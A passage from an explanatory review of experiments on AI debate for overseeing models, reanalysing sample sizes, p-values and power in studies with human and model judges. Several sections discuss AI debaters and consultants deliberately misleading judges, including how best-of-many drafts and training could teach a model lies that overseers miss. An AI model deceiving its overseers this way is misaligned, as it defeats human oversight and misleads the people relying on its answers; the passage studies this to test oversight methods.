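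In the second experiment, participants read long answers by GPT-4 and checked them online. GPT-4 also gave half the participants guidance on how to research its claims. The guidance did not help overall, and both groups became more confident in the answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. Although the experiment did not involve debate, it suggests that a search engine may not keep a judge who already expects the model to be right from trusting wrong answers.

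The researchers also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people who talked to a model outperformed both the model and people working alone. They concluded that the people who talked to the model probably did well partly because they knew things the model did not. That advantage will shrink as models improve, and it could inflate the results of any study whose judges already know something about the subject.

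### Unfamiliar science

In an October 2026 paper, Carro and colleagues tried to minimize such knowledge. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten subjects such as mirror life (molecules and organisms that are mirror images of natural ones) and exascale computing. Both debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and each made three speeches of up to 100 words. The study had 507 participants in five conditions, and those who judged alone each saw one session.

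Judges were right 41.3% of the time before a debate and 57.6% afterwards (p = 0.028, adjusted for multiple tests). In consultancy, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% before, 48.8% after). The percentages are consistent with a debate group of 92 people, with 38 right before and 53 after, and a consultancy group of 80.

The researchers wanted judges to start near 50% accuracy. In each condition, about half of the participants held a correct general belief about the subject, for example that people have built supersonic aircraft, and the other half believed the opposite. The false statement in each pair agreed with the false general belief, so participants with that belief tended to choose it. Across the study, judges averaged 48.5% accuracy before seeing any arguments.

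The debate group started lower than this, possibly by chance. If 92 people guessed at random, their score would be at least that far from 50% about 12% of the time. The low start makes the 16-point gain look more impressive than the final score of 57.6%, which is not clearly better than guessing for a group of this size. The nine-point difference from consultancy could also be chance.

Another group also read a debate, then discussed it with one to three others. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% before the discussion began, although this gain was not significant after adjustment (p = 0.118). This is somewhat reassuring, because the two groups started at different levels of accuracy and reached similar ones after reading the debate. Discussion did not improve accuracy, which was 62.2% afterwards.

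Voting worked better than discussion. When Carro and colleagues combined individual verdicts into group decisions, weighting each verdict by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it (p = 0.028). As in the story debates, confident verdicts were more reliable, but judges who were at least 75% confident were right 74% of the time, compared with 94% at the same threshold in the story debates.

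The researchers also tested whether judges learned something general from a debate. One group read a debate about one question and then answered another question on the same subject. They were right 58.4% of the time, about as often as judges who answered the question they had read about. This is consistent with judges applying what they had learned to the new question, but the score was not significantly above 50%.

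AI judges weaker than Claude Opus 4.5 showed no consistent benefit. Without instructions to hold a particular belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the change was not quite significant. These models already knew most of the answers. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge information it lacks, which fits the earlier results with hidden articles.

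### Has the dishonest side become harder to catch?

In 2023, judges had little trouble telling when GPT-4 was lying. Rahman and colleagues' results for GPT-4o look very different. Their breakdown by consultant implies that judges were right 84% of the time when the consultant argued for the truth, but only 37% when it argued for a falsehood. Before judges spoke to the dishonest consultants, 61% of their answers had been correct.

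Debates with the same model raised accuracy to 70%, although one debater was always dishonest. This is better evidence for debate than the 2023 GPT-4 results, because a dishonest consultant alone could now fool most judges, so an opponent had something to correct.

GPT-4o may not have been much better than GPT-4 at misleading judges. The judges in 2023 had far more practice and no fixed limit on rounds, whereas those judging the COVID-19 claims had three rounds and completed an average of 6.6 consultancies each. No study has had the same judges question both models.

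Training for honesty still affects these experiments. Carro and colleagues had each debater keep one general position throughout, because they worried that models trained to be truthful would otherwise drift towards agreement and express the same view in different words. Khan and colleagues found that choosing the most persuasive of many drafts helped dishonest consultants more than honest ones, at least with a model judge. They suggest that models already argue well for correct answers, and that the extra drafts let them find deceptive approaches they would not otherwise use.

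A model's first attempt at a lie may therefore understate how well it could deceive people. All of these experiments relied on prompts and, in some cases, a choice among drafts. None trained a model to mislead human judges, so people have yet to judge debates in which the dishonest debater has learned from its failed attempts.

The table lists the comparisons that used human judges. Its "single adviser" column gives consultancy results, except for *Confirmation bias*, where participants had an ordinary conversation with a model.

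| Study | Subject | Debaters | Judgments | Before or without help | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues, 2024 | Hidden stories | GPT-4 Turbo | 953 by 21 people | 60% (other questions) | 78% | 88% |
| New York University pilots, 2024 | Computer code | GPT-4 Turbo; Claude 3 Opus | 40, with five people in each pilot | Not tested | Too accurate for a useful test | No valid comparison |
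| Rahman and colleagues, 2025 | COVID-19 claims | GPT-4o | 896 by 68 people | 61.4% (consultancy); 63.2% (debate) | 60.0% | 70.1% |
| *Confirmation bias*, 2025 | Law, medicine and Lojban | OpenAI model, arguments without replies | 768 by 192 people | 55% | 69% | 73% |
| Carro and colleagues, 2026 | Unfamiliar science and technology | Claude Opus 4.5 | About 172, one per person | 51.3% (consultancy); 41.3% (debate) | 48.8% | 57.6% |

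## How much can studies this small show?

The 2023 experiment suggests that debate beat consultancy, but its sample is too small to show by how much. A bigger sample would make the estimate for short stories more precise, but it would not show whether debate still works when the debaters reason better than the judge or lie better than the participants did.

### The ten-point difference

Michael and colleagues report accuracies of 84% for human debate and 74% for human consultancy, with a p-value of 0.04, but not the number of correct verdicts. The percentages are consistent with 130 correct verdicts in 154 debates and 71 in 96 consultancies. The intervals, power estimates and alternative p-values below are calculated from these reconstructed counts unless the text credits them to the paper.

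The usual test divides the difference by its standard error, on the assumption that both formats share the overall accuracy of 80.4%:

$$z = \frac{0.1046}{\sqrt{0.804 \times 0.196 \times \left(\frac{1}{154}+\frac{1}{96}\right)}} \approx \frac{0.1046}{0.0516} \approx 2.03$$

If the formats were equally accurate, chance would produce a difference at least this large, in either direction, about 4% of the time, which matches the published p-value. A continuity correction, which accounts for verdicts being counted in whole numbers, raises the p-value to about 0.06. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly 0 to 21 points, so the data are consistent with almost no benefit and with one twice as large as reported.

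One more correct verdict in the consultancies would have raised the uncorrected p-value from 0.04 to 0.07. That would be only slightly weaker evidence, so this is no reason to discard the result, but a p-value below 0.05 doesn't settle it.

The comparison with GPT-4 is even less certain. Debate did about two points worse than consultancy with GPT-4, with an interval from 15 points worse to 10 points better, so the data do not rule out a benefit as large as the one with people. Debate's advantage was about 13 points greater with people than with GPT-4, but a difference of that size could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.13). Debate may not have helped with GPT-4 because GPT-4 is a weak liar, or the apparent lack of benefit may be due to chance.

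The error analysis covers 24 mistaken debates and 25 mistaken consultancies. Honest debaters failed to use important evidence in 46% of the mistaken debates (interval 28% to 65%), and the judge could not extract key evidence in 52% of the mistaken consultancies (interval 33% to 70%).

### How many debates would be enough?

Researchers usually want at least an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, which statisticians call 80% power. If the true accuracies are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of sessions needed in each condition is roughly

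$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The table's figures hold if judges are right in 84% of debates and sessions are independent.

| True advantage of debate | Sessions needed per condition | Chance of a significant benefit with 154 debates and 96 consultancies |
|---|---|---|
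| 15 points | 120 | 79% |
| 10 points | 260 | 49% |
| 5 points | 940 | 17% |

Even if debate's true advantage were ten points, an experiment of this size would fail to detect it about half the time. To detect it reliably, researchers would need about 520 sessions in total. A co-author of the study estimated in an online discussion that each human debate took about two person-hours. If consultancies took as long, the larger experiment would need over 1,000 person-hours, plus time to recruit and train participants.

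Small studies also tend to overestimate the effects they detect. With samples this small, only a difference of about ten points or more reaches significance. If the true advantage were five points, any study of this size that detected it would have to report at least twice that. The later studies with language models as debaters also found differences of nine or ten points, which makes a large overestimate less likely, but they don't give a more precise estimate for debates between people.

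### Shared stories and changing judges

All of these calculations treat each session as independent, which Michael and colleagues acknowledge is not strictly true. They ran several debates about each story, and sometimes about the same question, because reading a story takes a long time. The averages in their appendix imply that the human debates covered about 54 stories and 107 questions, and the human consultancies about 51 stories and 61 questions. If the correct answer is easy to defend in a particular story, the third debate about that story adds less information than the first.

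The loss depends on how similar the outcomes are within a story. With *m* sessions per story and a correlation of *ρ* between their outcomes, the effective number of sessions is approximately

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

With 2.87 debates and 1.88 consultancies per story, a correlation of only 0.1 between results on the same story would reduce the effective sample size from 154 to about 130 for debates and from 96 to about 88 for consultancies. The p-value would rise to about 0.06.

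Michael and colleagues checked whether verdicts on the same story were correlated by comparing the variance within stories with the variance across the whole dataset. If the story largely determined the outcome, the variance within stories would be much lower. In human debates the variance was 0.15 within stories and 0.13 overall, and in human consultancies it was 0.19 and 0.20. These figures suggest that the correlation is not large, but a correlation of 0.1 would reduce a variance of 0.13 only to about 0.12, a difference too small to detect with two or three sessions per story.

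The conditions also had different mixes of participants, since human debates began in February and consultancies in June. To adjust for this, Michael and colleagues fitted a mixed-effects model, which estimates the effect of each condition while allowing judges to differ in skill:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma(\beta_0 + \beta_s + u_j + u_{sj})$$

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. *β*₀ is the baseline for human debate, and *β*ₛ is the change from that baseline in condition *s*. *u*ⱼ is the general skill of judge *j*, and *u*ₛⱼ is that judge's extra skill in condition *s*. The estimated baseline was 1.8 and the estimated effect of human consultancy was −0.7, so an average judge would be right in about 86% of debates and 75% of consultancies. The difference remained significant, though barely (p = 0.0487).

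The model adjusts for who judged but not for the story, the question or who argued, so a few persuasive consultants or unusually hard stories could still have affected the result. It also doesn't adjust for the date. By June, participants had more practice at judging, which should have helped them in consultancies, but the consultancy format was new to them, which should have hurt. Comparing consultancies only with debates from the same months would have avoided this problem but left even fewer sessions.

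Later studies have a similar problem. Khan and colleagues collected 953 human judgments, but on only 47 questions. Collecting more judgments on the same questions helps measure how well people judge those questions, but not whether debate would work on others.

### The two best judges

The two judges with perfect records were study authors. They judged 36 of the 154 human debates, nearly a quarter. The other judges were right in 94 of 118 debates, or 80%.

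Comparing that 80% with the 74% for consultancy would be unfair, because the consultancy figure still includes any sessions the two authors judged, and removing the best performers after seeing the results makes any method look worse. Their perfect record may also be partly luck, since a judge who is wrong 8% of the time would have about a 5% chance of getting 36 debates right in a row. The mixed-effects model implies that judges differ only moderately in skill in human debates, with accuracies of 79% for a judge one standard deviation below average and 90% for a judge one above. In consultancies with GPT-4, the range is much wider, from 52% to 97%.

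Both authors knew what result the team hoped for. That knowledge could not have revealed the answer, because the software hid which debater was honest, but it could have made them more patient. One later said they had done comparatively worse in the other conditions. This could reflect a real advantage for debate, but it could also reflect greater effort or more practice in debates.

Another check is to use the same judge for both debates and consultancies. A researcher on the study by Khan and colleagues wrote online that they had also given the 2023 transcripts to GPT-4, which was more accurate on the debates than on the consultancies. A different mix of judges can't explain that result, but the researcher gave no figures, and the original judges' questions had still shaped the transcripts.

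### Is the result close to nothing?

In an argument about the paper on an online forum, one critic objected to the abstract calling debate promising and said readers should treat the difference between 84% and 74% as a negative result. The critic noted that the error bars were wide and that only one pair among the four conditions differed significantly in accuracy (p = 0.04). The critic also suspected that academics would have presented any result as positive, but was glad that someone had run the experiment.

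One author replied that they had always regarded human debate against human consultancy as the main comparison, so they did not correct for multiple tests. They had expected debate and consultancy to diverge as the experts became more skilled, so a difference should appear in this comparison. The author wished they had more data, but said that good data of this kind were very hard to collect.

Four conditions allow six pairwise comparisons. If all six counted equally, a Bonferroni correction (dividing the significance threshold by the number of tests) would lower the threshold from 0.05 to about 0.008, and the result would no longer be significant. A single planned comparison needs no correction. However, the paper mentions no analysis plan registered in advance, and the researchers developed consultancy only after four months of human debates, so readers have only the author's word that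 this comparison was planned. That claim is believable because the researchers introduced consultancy to test whether a second expert helps. The critic's objection to the number of comparisons is therefore weaker than the objection to the sample size. The reply explains the sample size but does not answer the objection to it.

The accusation of bias is hard to defend because the same group had already published two null results on the same dataset. Bowman had announced the first as a negative result and the second in a comment below that announcement. The critic has a stronger case against the abstract, which also treats the limited comparison between people and GPT-4 as evidence of a trend.

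The author also argued that the benefit of debate should be small in this experiment because the expertise gap was small. The debaters' only advantage was access to a story that takes about half an hour to read. The researchers could not easily make the gap larger, because they needed a new gap for every question a judge answered. A persistent judge could also make a lot of progress by questioning a consultant. This argument is a good reason not to treat a small difference as evidence against debate, but it does not show that a larger gap would produce a larger benefit, since the experiment had only one size of gap.

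The author's best point is that judges chose when to stop, so the number of rounds they used is a result alongside their accuracy. They needed fewer rounds in human debates than in any other condition (p < 0.0001 in the paper), and they were still more accurate than in consultancies. If debate's only effect had been to keep judges reading for longer, they would have used more rounds. The critic accepted from the start that the finding about length was solid.

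### Knowing the story is not thinking better

A thousand more debates about science fiction would make the estimate for science fiction more precise, but wouldn't show whether the result holds in other domains. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael lists the use of a single domain as a caveat and calls it "a little bit disappointing" that Kenton and colleagues found no clear benefit on tasks without a hidden text.

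Debates about stories also leave open what happens when the judge has the facts but cannot follow the reasoning. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes an attempt to create that situation with judges who could not program. According to *When does debate help a weak judge?*, earlier results look positive mainly when debaters can show the judge evidence that the judge lacks, and are small or null in other settings. Before turning to QuALITY, Khan and colleagues spent a few weeks on debates in which nothing was hidden from the judge, and could not improve on the judge's unaided answers. One of them considered this only weak evidence against debate, because most of the judge models were poor and the effort was brief.

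Some expertise may also be impossible to convey in a debate. Michael and colleagues give the examples of knowing a language and a specialist's intuition, which people learn from a great many cases. A native speaker can be sure that a sentence sounds wrong without being able to say why. Debaters with this kind of knowledge might be right but have no short argument or piece of evidence to show the judge.

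### Evidence that nobody can dispute

Certified quotes give the judge a set of facts that neither debater can fake. But in many real disputes, people disagree about the evidence itself, such as whether a measurement is reliable or a document is genuine. Michael and colleagues propose other kinds of checkable evidence, including program outputs, web pages and new experiments for the judge to carry out. Each has its own weaknesses, and success with quotes is only weak evidence that these other kinds would work too.

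Michael and colleagues compare debate with trials in which each side's lawyer argues as forcefully as possible. Critics of such trials say that the more skilful lawyer has an advantage, that prosecutors often have more money and better access to the evidence, and that lawyers may withhold evidence until the trial. The story experiments avoid most of these problems because both debaters have the same text and similar training. AI developers could likewise use copies of one model on both sides. But critics also say that opposing lawyers distort the facts, and equal resources would not prevent that. Michael and colleagues leave open whether weighing two opposing accounts leads to the truth.

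The experiments also depend on an answer key, which marks one answer as correct even when the question is ambiguous. A person who asks an AI system an ambiguous question has no key, and the best answer may depend on why they are asking. Michael and colleagues suggest that debaters might have to ask about the judge's situation and goals before committing to an answer. They also warn that a debater could use that conversation to talk the judge into a misleading version of the question.

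### Assigned sides

When players choose their own answers, as in the original game, both may be wrong, especially early in training or on hard questions. The judge's verdict should still push the system towards the truth, perhaps by rewarding the less mistaken answer. Michael says in *Empirical Progress on Debate* that researchers have hardly explored how to achieve this. Measuring how often a correct answer beats a wrong one cannot show whether such a method would work.

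Players in the original game can also argue that nobody can settle the question. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward a player who admits ignorance and can justify it. Every debate will end in "we cannot know" if it is too easy to win this way, and players will have to bluff if it is too hard. In the story debates, judges could report 50%, but neither debater could win by arguing for 50%.

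### Lies that nobody tried

The rate at which honest human debaters win is an average over the lies their opponents happened to tell, so a high rate does not show that honesty wins under optimal play. Irving and Askell warn in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that honesty might beat debaters chosen at random even though practised debaters would learn to lie successfully.

Suppose that ordinary lies fool the judge in 13% of debates and one unusual kind of lie does so in 80%. If dishonest debaters hit on the unusual kind in 4% of debates, the honest side's win rate is

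$$1 - (0.96 \times 0.13 + 0.04 \times 0.80) \approx 84\%$$

This is the figure from 2023. In 154 debates, the unusual lie would appear about six times, and readers of the transcripts would have little reason to notice it. An AI system trained to win would use it in every debate, and unless the honest side found a reply, its win rate would fall to 20%.

More generally, let *w*(*h*, *d*) be the probability that honest strategy *h* beats dishonest strategy *d*. If people lie in way *d* with frequency *q*(*d*), an experiment measures the first quantity below, whereas the case for training by debate depends on the second:

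$$\sum_d q(d)\,w(h,d) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_h \min_d w(h,d)$$

For any fixed *h*, the honest side's win rate against the best liar cannot exceed its average win rate, so better liars can only lower it. But in the second expression the honest side also plays its best strategy, and the honest debaters of 2023 made many avoidable mistakes. The win rate under optimal play could therefore be higher or lower than 84%. Collecting more debates from the same people would make the estimate of their average win rate more precise, but the win rate under optimal play would still be unknown.

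Irving and Askell suggest letting debaters practise against each other and keeping those who win most often, though they acknowledge that a better strategy might exist. The 2023 study partly did this by hiring competitive debaters and giving them months of practice. But with 154 debates among 19 people, each person had an average of only eight turns as the liar, while the liar in the MNIST game tried 10,000 continuations before every move. Competitive debating experience may not help much either, because students arguing an assigned side usually don't have to invent facts about a text their opponent has also read.

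Irving and colleagues point out that no practical system will play optimally, so it matters how nearly optimal debaters behave. They hope that such debaters would sometimes miss a good argument but would not deliberately mislead the judge, and they concede that this hope is "far from a solid argument". A trained debater could be nearly optimal on average and still lie on the few questions where its opponent reliably misses the refutation.
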